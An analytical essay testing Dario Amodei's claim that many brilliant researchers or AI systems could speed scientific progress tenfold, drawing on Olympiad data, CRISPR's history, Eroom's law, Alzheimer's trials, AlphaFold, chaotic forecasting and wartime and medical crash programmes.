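The scores predicted later achievement surprisingly well, given that everyone who reaches the contest is already exceptional. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from one of the ten leading departments.

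Agarwal and Gaulé then compared contestants with the same score from richer and poorer countries. Those from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations. If anything, this understates the waste, since a teenager who reaches a given score with less coaching is probably more talented.

Some of the missing mathematicians presumably did valuable work as engineers or programmers, which a count of mathematics papers leaves out. The Soviet case also shows why the world would not necessarily have gained all the papers they didn't write. If each had taken a university post from somebody else, the gain would have been only the difference between their work and that person's. That difference could still be large, because the contest results suggest that ability varies a lot even near the very top. That variation also counts against the idea that the best scientists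 are already close to a ceiling on useful intelligence.

### Amodei's three signs

None of these cases involved anything near a tenfold increase in talent. Amodei argues that biology would respond to such an increase, based on how its largest advances come about. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries account for more than half of its progress. Many are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, and optogenetics, which makes neurons fire in response to light. His guess of a tenfold speed-up refers to these discoveries, and he gives three signs that talent limits their rate. The same few people often make several of them, they could often have been made years earlier, and successful projects are often "scrappy" or began as afterthoughts.

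#### The same few people

Amodei gives no count, but examples are easy to find. Karl Deisseroth and Edward Boyden worked together on optogenetics. Deisseroth's laboratory later developed CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and Boyden's developed expansion microscopy, which swells a specimen so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail. Amodei mentions all three techniques.

Pure chance would almost never produce such repetition. If 100,000 biologists were all equally likely to make each of 40 major discoveries, the probability that any of them would make two would be less than 1%. But success brings money, good students and a well-equipped laboratory, so someone who has made one major discovery is better placed to make another, even if they are no more able than their rivals.

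The Olympiad results help separate these explanations because the contestants had no laboratories or reputations when they took the test, yet their scores predicted what they achieved decades later. This evidence is from mathematics, not biology, but it makes it hard to believe that repeated success comes entirely from the advantages of earlier success.

Luck matters as well. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), analysed thousands of scientific careers and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. They explain this with a simple model:

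impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Q is specific to each scientist and stays roughly constant throughout a career. Which of a scientist's papers becomes famous therefore depends on luck, but scientists with a high Q do better on average. Because Q is estimated from citations, it may partly reflect a prestigious employer or a large grant.

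This much luck doesn't undermine Amodei's claim about a large group. If each project's success depends partly on luck, more people can attempt more projects, and people with a high Q can expect better results from each one. So the repeated names are fairly good evidence that ability matters in research, though we can't infer from them how many discoveries remain.

#### Discoveries that could have come earlier

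In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that most discoveries are "multiples", which two or more people make independently at about the same time. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 examples. His argument is a reason to doubt that discoveries are usually late. If several people reach the same result within months of each other, losing one of them delays the result by only those months, and adding another person mostly duplicates it.

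Merton still thought genius mattered, because great scientists take part in a great many multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person). The physicist Lord Kelvin was involved in at least 32, which he shared with some 30 other people, so it took about 30 scientists to find separately what Kelvin found alone. On this account, a genius can be replaced, but only by many other scientists, and a country with millions of Kelvins would very quickly make the discoveries that were already possible. It would then have to wait for new ones to become possible, or make them possible itself.

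Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He writes that people had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This makes the delay look simpler than it was:

- In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed an odd repeating pattern in the DNA of a bacterium. They did not know what it was for.
- In 2005 three groups independently reported that the stretches of DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested an immune system. An experiment confirmed this in 2007.
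- In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier's group described a second RNA molecule that the best-known version of the system needs in order to work.
- In 2012 Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that they could direct the system to cut DNA at a place of their choosing. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Lithuania reached much the same result independently.
- In early 2013 several groups used it to edit human cells.

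Researchers turned the immune system into a tool about five to seven years after recognising it, so they had known about it for only the last part of the 25 years. Once they had the last missing part, the tool took about one more year. By the end, several able groups were racing each other, and one more would probably have made little difference.

The 18 years before 2005 are better evidence for Amodei's view. Very few people studied the repeats. Francisco Mojica, in Spain, worked on them for more than a decade, and several journals rejected his paper on the match with viruses. A larger group of good researchers might well have understood the repeats sooner. But Mojica found the match by searching databases of known DNA sequences, which contained far fewer viruses in the early 1990s, so part of the delay was spent waiting for other people to produce the data.

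The missed opportunity also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. Bacterial genomes contained many unexplained features, and nobody could tell in 1987 that this one would transform biology. To be reasonably sure of finding it early, researchers would have had to investigate hundreds of others that yielded nothing important. That is an argument for having many more researchers, but the effort needed to get CRISPR earlier includes all of those investigations.

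Amodei adds that discoveries are often delayed because other scientists do not support a promising direction, and gives the work behind mRNA vaccines as an example. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for that work, spent years failing to win grants, and her university demoted her. She already had the talent, and more researchers like her would have faced the same grant committees, so her case is a more direct argument for better funding decisions than for more talent.

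Late discoveries therefore only partly support Amodei's view. More good researchers could probably have developed CRISPR some years earlier, but not the full 25, because several of the steps had to happen in order.

#### Small beginnings

Many great discoveries began as small projects, but this is the weakest of the three signs because of *survivorship bias*, the error of studying only the successes. Suppose biologists start 1,000 small projects, of which 1% lead to a major discovery, and ten very large ones, of which 20% do. The small projects produce ten discoveries and the large ones produce two. Someone who looks only at these twelve successes will see mostly small projects, even though each large project was 20 times as likely to succeed.

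Small projects might still be the better investment if they cost less than a twentieth as much. To find out, we would need to know how many projects of each kind failed and what they cost, and Amodei gives neither figure. Cheap successes show that a major discovery doesn't always require a huge budget, but not that ingenuity was the limiting factor, since the leaders of the thousand small projects may have been equally ingenious and differed mainly in luck.

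People who agree that a few tools drive biology can still disagree about what holds back the invention of new ones. *Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press' reply to Amodei, focuses on the speed of experiments and the complexity of living systems. It argues that progress on both would make it possible to build broadly useful AI models of cells and molecules, which would make tools like CRISPR much easier to invent. If so, a large group of brilliant biologists might do best to make experiments faster before trying to invent the next CRISPR.

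## When the missing thing is data

People who doubt that more talent would speed up science often say that science is "limited by data". The phrase covers at least four situations, and the second premise, that able people can supply missing data and shorten experiments, fares differently in each:

- *Nobody has the data.* Particle physicists have no measurements at energies above those of their largest collider.
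- *The data measure the wrong thing.* Drug companies have plenty of results from mice, but these are often a poor guide to what happens in patients.
- *Nobody has worked out what the data contain.* For decades biologists had thousands of protein structures and could not use them to predict new ones reliably.
- *The system is unpredictable whatever anyone measures.* Astronomers cannot calculate where the Earth will be in its orbit in 200 million years, and better telescopes would hardly help.

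### Particle physics after the Higgs boson

In 2012, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. It was the last missing particle of the Standard Model, the equations that describe all known elementary particles. They had also hoped to find particles outside the model, which does not explain dark matter or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Wolchover (2026) recounts in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* that no such particles appeared, and that the more precise the collider's measurements have become, the better they fit the Standard Model. In 2012, the physicist Mikhail Shifman asked how physicists could "guess something about nature" without experiments to guide them.

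Extra theorists can do little when data is missing. In December 2015, two experiments at the LHC reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of 750 GeV, which might have meant a new particle six times as heavy as the Higgs. Within months, theorists had written more than 350 papers with possible explanations, according to the conference summary *QCD and High Energy Interactions* (2016). The excess disappeared when new data arrived. *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess* (2016), a long review, has an added note calling the whole discussion "a disproportionate amplification of a quantum fluctuation".

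Chance alone would produce a signal as strong as the original only a few times in a million, but physicists search for bumps in many places. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) estimates that if they had about 10,000 chances to see something so unlikely, the probability of at least one false alarm was around 5%. Ten times as many theorists might have written 3,500 papers, but they would still have had to wait for more data from the collider.

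People who could get the next collider built sooner would be far more useful. The LHC began operating about 15 years after it was approved. The United States had started building a machine with about three times the LHC's energy, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) thinks that the American machine would probably have found the Higgs years earlier, and that the two projects differed in political will, not physics.

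The proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre ring. CERN, which runs the LHC, expects its council to decide on the project by 2028 (CERN, 2026). *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (heise online) gives the mid-to-late 2040s as the target for first operation. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) reports that the funding is unsettled. So far, a draft EU budget includes €3 billion for the project and private donors have pledged €860 million (Fountas, 2026, *Regrouping for success*).

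The new ring would first collide electrons to make precise measurements. Proton collisions at about seven times the LHC's energy would follow towards the end of the century. Even those might reveal nothing new, because undiscovered particles could be up to a million billion times heavier than any the LHC can produce.

A large group of brilliant physicists and engineers could still help. They might design a cheaper machine, such as a collider for muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. American physicists want to build one, but it needs major inventions and would take roughly 30 years. The group could also search the existing data more thoroughly. Matt Strassler, a particle physicist, told Wolchover that the data may still contain signs of lightweight particles. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, expects that if anyone is building a collider ten years from now, AI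 will be doing the construction.

Particle physics has had plenty of talent but not the money or political support to use it freely, so it does not refute the second premise. It does show that talented researchers without those things can wait a very long time. Adam Falkowski, another particle physicist, has watched able young researchers leave for other fields because any reward is so distant.

### Drug discovery and Eroom's law

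Drug companies have had more money and better tools. According to *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), chemists in the 1980s and 1990s became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the cost of testing molecules against a protein fell tenfold. Yet the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a nearly hundredfold fall overall. This trend is called *Eroom's law*, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

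Scannell and Bosley use *predictive validity*, which is how well a test result predicts the outcome that matters, to explain how this could happen. They measure it as the correlation between drug candidates' scores in a test, such as one on mice, and their performance in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it is no better than choosing at random.

A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and that a company picks the molecule with the highest score. On average:

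true quality of the winner = validity × the winner's test score

The best of 10,000 molecules scores about 3.85 standard deviations above the average molecule, the best of 100,000 about 4.39 and the best of a million about 4.86. The top score rises slowly because extreme values on a bell curve are rare.

| Predictive validity | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
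| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 2.20 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 2.64 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 3.47 | 3.95 | 4.38 |

Improving the test from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the quality of the chosen molecule from 1.93 to 2.31. To get the same gain with the old test, the company would have to screen about 300,000 molecules, 30 times as many. If the test is nearly worthless, even screening a hundred times as many molecules gains almost nothing.

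Scannell and Bosley calculate something slightly different, the share of chosen candidates that would succeed, and reach a similar result. Over much of the range they examined, a gain of 0.1 in validity raises that share more than a tenfold increase in screening does. Validity has a larger effect when candidates go through several tests in a row. In one of their examples, a tenth of candidates are good enough and each of four tests passes only the top tenth. If all the correlations are 0.9, the company screens 22 candidates for each success. If they are 0.3, it screens about 739, and more than half of the candidates that pass every test are still failures.

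Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average validity of tests has fallen because researchers stop needing the good ones. A test that accurately predicts how patients will respond soon yields good treatments, and researchers move on to diseases for which they have only bad tests. Nobody has measured validity over the decades, so this remains a hypothesis, and stricter regulation or competition from good older drugs may also explain part of the decline. But drug approvals picked up after about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

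If they are right, extra researchers could add a great deal by inventing better tests but would add little by screening more molecules. The field still has plenty of useful work to do, but much of its effort has gone to the wrong task. One reason is that a company can patent a new molecule fairly easily, whereas everyone working on a disease shares most of the benefit of a better way to model it.

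### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's research provides a clear example of misleading tests. Ordinary mice do not get the disease, so in the 1990s researchers gave mice human genes with mutations that cause rare inherited forms of it. The mice developed many plaques, clumps of a protein called amyloid that also build up in patients' brains. But most of these mice lost few neurons, while patients lose many. Tests on such mice are fairly good at showing whether a drug removes amyloid, but much less reliable for predicting whether it will help a person.

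In 1999 an experimental Alzheimer's vaccine prevented and reduced plaques in mice. Researchers stopped a trial in patients in 2002 after some of them developed brain inflammation. Later autopsies found patients who had almost no plaques left but had still declined into severe dementia. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 244 Alzheimer's drugs in trials between 2002 and 2012. One won approval, and it only eases symptoms.

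More recent results are better, though still modest. Results came out in 2022 from a trial of the amyloid antibody lecanemab in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 for those on a placebo, so their decline was 27% slower. In a trial published in 2023, donanemab, a similar antibody, slowed decline by 29% on the same scale. Both drugs remove most of the amyloid, but they cause brain swelling or small bleeds in a substantial minority of patients. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of about half a point.

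Amyloid therefore has some predictive validity, but not much, since drugs that clear nearly all the plaques are only partly successful against the disease. The drugs may be given too late. A rare gene variant found in Iceland supports this idea, because it reduces amyloid production throughout life and protects its carriers. Another trial, which began in 2014, gave the antibody solanezumab to people who had plaques but no symptoms. Results reported in 2023 showed that the drug had not slowed their decline. But solanezumab does not clear plaques, so after nine years the trial had not settled whether clearing them early would help.

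Other approaches have had similar problems. In November 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk reported two trials of semaglutide, its diabetes and weight-loss drug, in 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's. The drug improved biological markers of the disease but did not slow its progression. In the same month Johnson & Johnson stopped a trial of an antibody against tau, the other protein that accumulates in patients' brains, because it had not slowed decline either.

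Alzheimer's research challenges the second premise more than particle physics does, because it has had a great deal of money as well as talent. Thirty years passed between the first full statement of the amyloid theory, in 1992, and the lecanemab result. Some researchers complain that the theory's supporters kept rival ideas short of funds. If they did, researchers were less free to pursue those ideas than you would expect from the field's budget.

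The problem extends beyond Alzheimer's. According to the review *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised trials in people. There was no evidence that animal results for stroke carried over, despite massive investment.

### AlphaFold and the protein archive

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Reading the sequence is easy, but finding the shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so biologists had long wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, did this in 2020. In a blind contest on shapes that experimenters had found but not yet published, its median score was about 92 out of 100, where around 90 is roughly as good as an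 experiment.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Experimenters had found the first protein structure in 1958, so the training data represent around 60 years of laboratory work. At $100,000 per structure, a rough figure that the archive's managers have used, replacing the data would cost $17 billion, about as much as the proposed collider. The system also learned from large collections of protein sequences, which hold clues to structure because two positions in a chain that tend to mutate together across species probably touch in the folded protein.

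The data alone were not enough to solve protein structure prediction. Research groups had competed in a prediction contest since 1994 and made slow progress for much of that time. Then the AlphaFold team, a few dozen people, largely solved the problem without doing any laboratory experiments of their own. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later rebuilt the system and found that it stayed surprisingly accurate when they trained it on only 10,000 protein chains. The Protein Data Bank held about that many structures by around 2000. Nobody could have built AlphaFold then, because the computing power and many of the sequences came later, but the information in the structures had gone partly unused for a long time.

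AlphaFold also shows how easily people mistake a hard problem for an impossible one. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who had cited protein folding among problems whose difficulty can grow exponentially with size. Gwern replies that results about such growth usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, and that good approximations for the cases that arise in practice may be much easier to find. Natural proteins are easier than the worst cases because evolution has mostly kept chains that fold reliably.

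Researchers can know a protein's shape without knowing whether blocking it will help a patient. When Scannell and Bosley wrote, protein structure databases had grown 300-fold in 25 years, yet drug research had become less efficient for most of that time. AlphaFold removed one obstacle for drug designers but did not improve the poor predictive validity of the models used to select drugs.

### Why better measurement hardly extends some forecasts

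The orbits of the inner planets are a well-studied example of a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially. According to *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012), an error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. The error grows about tenfold every 10 million years:

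error after t million years ≈ starting error × 10^(t/10)

A measurement ten times as accurate therefore extends the forecast by only 10 million years, and one a million times as accurate extends it by 60 million. To double the forecast from 100 to 200 million years, even far more intelligent astronomers would have to reduce the starting error 10 billion-fold, from 15 metres to 1.5 nanometres, roughly the width of ten atoms. They would also need to know, with similar precision, the position of every asteroid that tugs on the planets.

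It can be hard to tell whether a field has reached such a limit. Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used an AI weather model to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, and the adjusted forecasts stayed accurate for at least 33 days. These were *hindcasts*, forecasts of weather that had already happened, so the researchers could choose starting conditions to match the known outcome. The results suggest that good enough starting conditions exist, but not that anyone could find them in advance.

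The model itself may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that an AI weather model failed to reproduce how rapidly very small errors grow at first.

When able people can't predict exactly what a system will do, they can sometimes estimate the odds or control the system instead. Astronomers cannot say where Mercury will be in a billion years, but they have run about 2,500 simulations with slightly different starting points. In about 1% of them, its orbit became so stretched within five billion years that it could hit Venus or the Sun. On control, Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly them unaided, but computers keep them steady by correcting their course many times a second, without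 anyone having to forecast where they would tumble. Control works only for things small enough for us to steer, which so far excludes the weather and the planets.

### Kelly, Yudkowsky and the falling apple

In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the title word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thinking alone. He argues that no mind could work out how the human body ages by reading everything already published, because the published work doesn't contain the necessary facts. The experiments that would supply them take days, months or years of "calendar time". Even if physicists became 1,000 times smarter, he writes, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new".

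Kelly argues against the idea of an overnight transformation. He expects advanced AI to speed up science and hopes it will do so significantly. His essay is therefore compatible with much of what Amodei says, even though people often use the same argument against Amodei.

Four months earlier, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had published *That Alien Message*, a short story about a world in which the average person has an IQ of 140. One day the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of information per second. After six weeks the flickering stops for ten years. From a few such messages, humanity works out the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his data. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

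The theory behind this is sound. One bit can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 30 well-chosen bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and a video contains many millions of bits. But Yudkowsky himself notes that data unrelated to a question carry no information about it.

The physicist titotal uses this point to argue that the webcam would not be enough. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A video of them falling side by side shows no attraction, which if anything counts against Newton's theory. Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance around very heavy lead balls and shield it from draughts to detect the force between ordinary objects. titotal concedes that an AI could repeat the discoveries of physics far faster than people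 made them if it had the same experimental results.

Mercury's orbit supports Yudkowsky's argument better than the apple does. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, but nobody explained the drift until Einstein did so with general relativity in 1915. What was missing for those 56 years was a very unusual mind and the mathematics it needed. AlphaFold is a similar example, although it learned from a large dataset of 170,000 protein structures. The research group Forethought expects that when AI systems first match human AI researchers, they will still need more data than a person to learn something new, and will make up for it with speed and numbers. Such systems would still learn less from the same data than Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner.

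Yudkowsky's argument therefore works best for problems where people already have the relevant data, and Kelly's for problems where the data is missing. But nobody can be sure in advance which kind of problem they have. Before 2020, for example, many biologists would have expected laboratories to keep finding most protein structures one at a time.

### Building better instruments

Both arguments are mainly about minds limited to the data they are given. Capable researchers can often collect more, though how long this takes varies widely.

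Protein structures are an encouraging example. According to Scannell and Bosley, calculating one from X-ray images came to take at least 1,000 times fewer hours of work than it had 50 years earlier. Each structure is also a separate project, so ten times as many crystallographers with ten times the equipment could probably have filled the archive of known structures much sooner. AlphaFold might then have followed as soon as computers were fast enough. A large group of researchers is very well suited to collecting data that come in many independent pieces. It would have less effect on data from a collider, which is a single machine, unless someone also paid for more colliders.

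Researchers have used human genetics to improve the data in medicine without waiting for drug trials. Someone born with a variant that weakens a protein has, in effect, spent a lifetime on a drug that blocks that protein. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drug programmes with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The method needs DNA and health records from very large numbers of people, such as the 500,000 whom UK Biobank recruited between 2006 and 2010, and it works only where a useful variant occurs naturally.

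Alzheimer's researchers also built a tool to collect the data they lacked. Until the early 2000s, doctors could see amyloid plaques only at autopsy, and some trials enrolled many people who had none. In 2002 researchers first used a tracer that makes plaques visible in a brain scan of a living patient. Later trials could use these scans to enrol people with plaques and check whether a drug was removing them. Even so, lecanemab's success came 20 years after the first scan, partly because each trial has to wait for patients to decline.

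A better laboratory test for Alzheimer's drugs would face a further delay. Researchers can grow human neurons in a dish within weeks or months, but to find out whether results in the dish predict results in patients, they need some drugs that work in patients and some that fail. Hundreds of Alzheimer's drugs have failed, and only a couple have partly succeeded. Each new success would make the next test easier to judge, so extra research would probably improve the tests slowly at first and faster later.

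## How much large, well-staffed programmes have shortened the work

Governments have occasionally assembled a large group of able people with money and the power to build things, which is roughly what Amodei's claim describes. A *crash programme* is a large, well-funded effort to reach a stated technical goal much sooner than usual. Such programmes resemble his country of geniuses more closely than a few dozen émigré chemists do, but their effect is harder to measure because nobody ran the same project at the same time without the extra people.

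Some estimates imply that wartime programmes sped up research fivefold or tenfold. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) notes that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which housed the main American radar laboratory in the Second World War, judged that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) cites a historian's view that wartime malaria research made more progress in one year than in the previous ten. But MIT was assessing its own work, and malaria research before the war was easy to improve on because it was poorly funded and disorganised.

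### A ten-year project

A project might need three years of thinking, five years of experiments that have to follow one another, and two years of waiting for approval. Brilliant researchers might cut the thinking time to almost nothing and design the experiments well enough to need only half as many rounds.

| | Thinking | Experiments | Approval | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
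| At present | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | – |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1.4-fold |
| Half the rounds as well | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.2-fold |
| Instant experiments as well | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5-fold |
| One way to reach tenfold | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10-fold |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible while approval alone takes two years. It would require approval to be four times as fast, experiments to be ten times as fast, and thinking to take no time.

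The five years of experiments are hard to shorten because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. More money can sometimes remove this constraint. Suppose the experiments consist of five one-year rounds, and each round picks the best of four options. Running the rounds in sequence takes 20 experiments. A group with enough laboratories could instead test every combination at once, which takes 1,024 experiments but only one year, so the whole project would take three years. This works only if someone can list the options in advance, and it fails if the first round points to something nobody had considered.

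Apollo engineers saved time by skipping rounds of test flights. They had planned to test the Saturn V moon rocket one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed spaceflight, ordered them to fly the complete rocket on its first launch. That launch succeeded in 1967, and the third Saturn V carried astronauts around the Moon a year later.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in biology in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because he thinks many discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another and could be made in parallel.

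### The atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in late 1938. Physicists soon saw that a chain reaction might be possible, but they did not know how to make enough material for a bomb. In October 1941, when President Roosevelt told the research administrator Vannevar Bush to go ahead, Bush had only laboratory results, and nobody had yet produced a chain reaction.

The American atomic bomb programme had five candidate methods, three for separating the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs and two for making plutonium in a reactor. The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before any had been shown to work. They also overlapped the stages because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, so work on some of the huge production plants began before anyone had learned much from the pilot plants. They dropped two of the methods in 1943.

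The Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, three and a half years after Roosevelt tentatively approved the bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate. At its peak it employed roughly 125,000 people, most of them building and running plants.

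Making the material was the slowest part. The first reactor, in Chicago, would have had to run for 70,000 years to produce enough plutonium for one bomb. Some of the science also had to wait for plants that could make more plutonium. In spring 1944, the first plutonium from a larger reactor reached the design laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists found that it split spontaneously far more often than their earlier tiny samples had, so the simple bomb design they had planned would have fizzled. They switched to a harder design, which a small group had already been developing.

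The Soviet atomic bomb programme was close to an experiment in how long the work takes when others have already done much of the thinking. By 1945, Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union started a crash programme that August and tested a near copy in August 1949, taking slightly longer than the Americans had. The comparison is imperfect because the country was short of uranium and had just been devastated by war. But it suggests that much of the time went into mines, reactors and factories, which take time to build however well researchers plan them.

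### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years. Its leaders declared success in 2003, two years early, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Twenty centres in six countries produced the draft sequence. The basic method of reading DNA dated from 1977, and companies already sold machines that partly automated it, so researchers mainly needed to make a known process much cheaper.

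Reading DNA is almost ideal work for a large group, because each centre can take different pieces. But the Human Genome Project spent its early years mapping the chromosomes and improving its methods. In 1998 the company Celera announced that it would finish first, using a new generation of machines. The public project bought similar machines, and its coverage of the genome rose from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly 15 months. Adding thousands of technicians in 1990 could have sped up the reading, but each letter would have cost far more.

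Sequencing the last 8% of the human genome took until 2022. This part is mostly repetitive, and the machines of 2003 read DNA in fragments too short to show where each repeat belonged. Solving this required instruments that could read much longer fragments, and more people using the 2003 machines would not have been enough.

### Vaccines for Covid-19 and HIV

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later and injected the first volunteer in March. American regulators authorised two vaccines in December. New vaccines often take about ten years to develop, and the previous record, for mumps, was about four.

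Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, had a budget of roughly $18 billion and backed six main vaccine candidates at once. It paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies also overlapped trial phases that they would normally have run one after another. By early 2021, three of the six vaccines were in use in the United States.

The remaining time was harder to remove. In the trial by Pfizer and BioNTech, more than 40,000 volunteers received two injections three weeks apart, and the researchers then had to wait for enough of them to fall ill. The final analysis counted 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. The pandemic shortened the wait, since 170 cases of a rarer infection might have taken years to appear. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Amodei thinks approval should arguably have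 taken two months in all. That would have left about four weeks for cases to appear after the second dose took effect, and the companies would have had to start the large trial immediately, without first testing different doses. They would also have had very few doses to distribute.

Whether this counts as a tenfold speed-up depends on which year you count from. Researchers had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA so that it provoked less inflammation. A 2017 paper described a way to stabilise the spike protein of a related coronavirus, which both vaccines used. Without that earlier work, a crash programme in 2020 would have had much more left to do.

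In 1984 the US health secretary said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. For long periods since then, funders have spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the search, but no vaccine has been good enough for general use. HIV mutates very quickly, and within days of infection it hides inside the DNA of the patient's own cells. Most people recover from Covid, which was an early sign that a vaccine could work, but people almost never clear HIV naturally. HIV researchers were not short of money or talent compared with those in most fields, but they lacked an example of the immune response they were trying to produce.

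### The war on cancer

In a 1971 speech, President Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" to conquer cancer (quoted in Kantor and Whalley, *Moonshot*, 2023). Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in six years, to about $800 million. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, but the age-adjusted American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. By 2022 it had fallen by about a third from that peak, partly because fewer people smoked.

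In 1971 nobody knew what made a cell cancerous, so nobody could have drawn up a short list of possible cures and tried them all at once. The institute spent heavily on the search for cancer viruses, but most human cancers turned out to have other causes. It was 1982 before researchers identified a mutation that had turned a normal human gene into a cancer gene. The virus research still helped them find such genes and, later, understand HIV.

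Progress against childhood leukaemia was much greater, and most of the early gains came before 1971. In the early 1960s, fewer than one in ten children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common kind, survived five years. Drugs could make the disease disappear for a few months, but it came back. In 1962 St. Jude hospital in Memphis began a series of trials that combined the drugs, each building on the last. Doctors learned that leukaemia cells survived in the brain, where most drugs did not reach them, and that treating the brain early prevented many relapses. About half the children in the fifth trial, which began in 1967, were cured. In the fifteenth, which began in 2000, more than nine in ten survived at least five years.

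Most of that improvement came from better use of drugs that doctors already had in the 1970s and 1980s. Someone could in principle have written down the modern treatment decades earlier, but doctors had to find the right doses and combinations by treating children and waiting to see who relapsed. Only about 3,000 young Americans a year develop the disease, so testing 1,024 combinations at once would have left about three patients a year for each. Several national groups helped by running different trials in parallel and borrowing from one another. Doctors can also now get an answer sooner, because the number of leukaemia cells left after the first weeks of treatment predicts fairly well which children will relapse.

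### Why clinical trials take so long

A successful drug typically spends about ten years in trials and review. The first phase takes about two years and tests the drug's safety in a small number of people. The second looks for signs that it works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Each of these two phases takes three or four years, and regulatory review takes about another year. The phases run in order because the results of each are used to set the dose or choose the patients for the next. Most drugs that enter trials fail, largely because earlier tests are poor predictors of how a drug will perform in people, so finding a treatment for a disease may take several attempts.

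The size of a trial depends on how well the drug works. A common rule of thumb, for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference the drug makes to the average patient, measured in standard deviations. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while one that works four times as well needs only 25. This supports Amodei's argument that much of the slowness comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. If researchers invented better drugs, they could finish recruiting sooner, though they would still have to wait for the disease to take its course.

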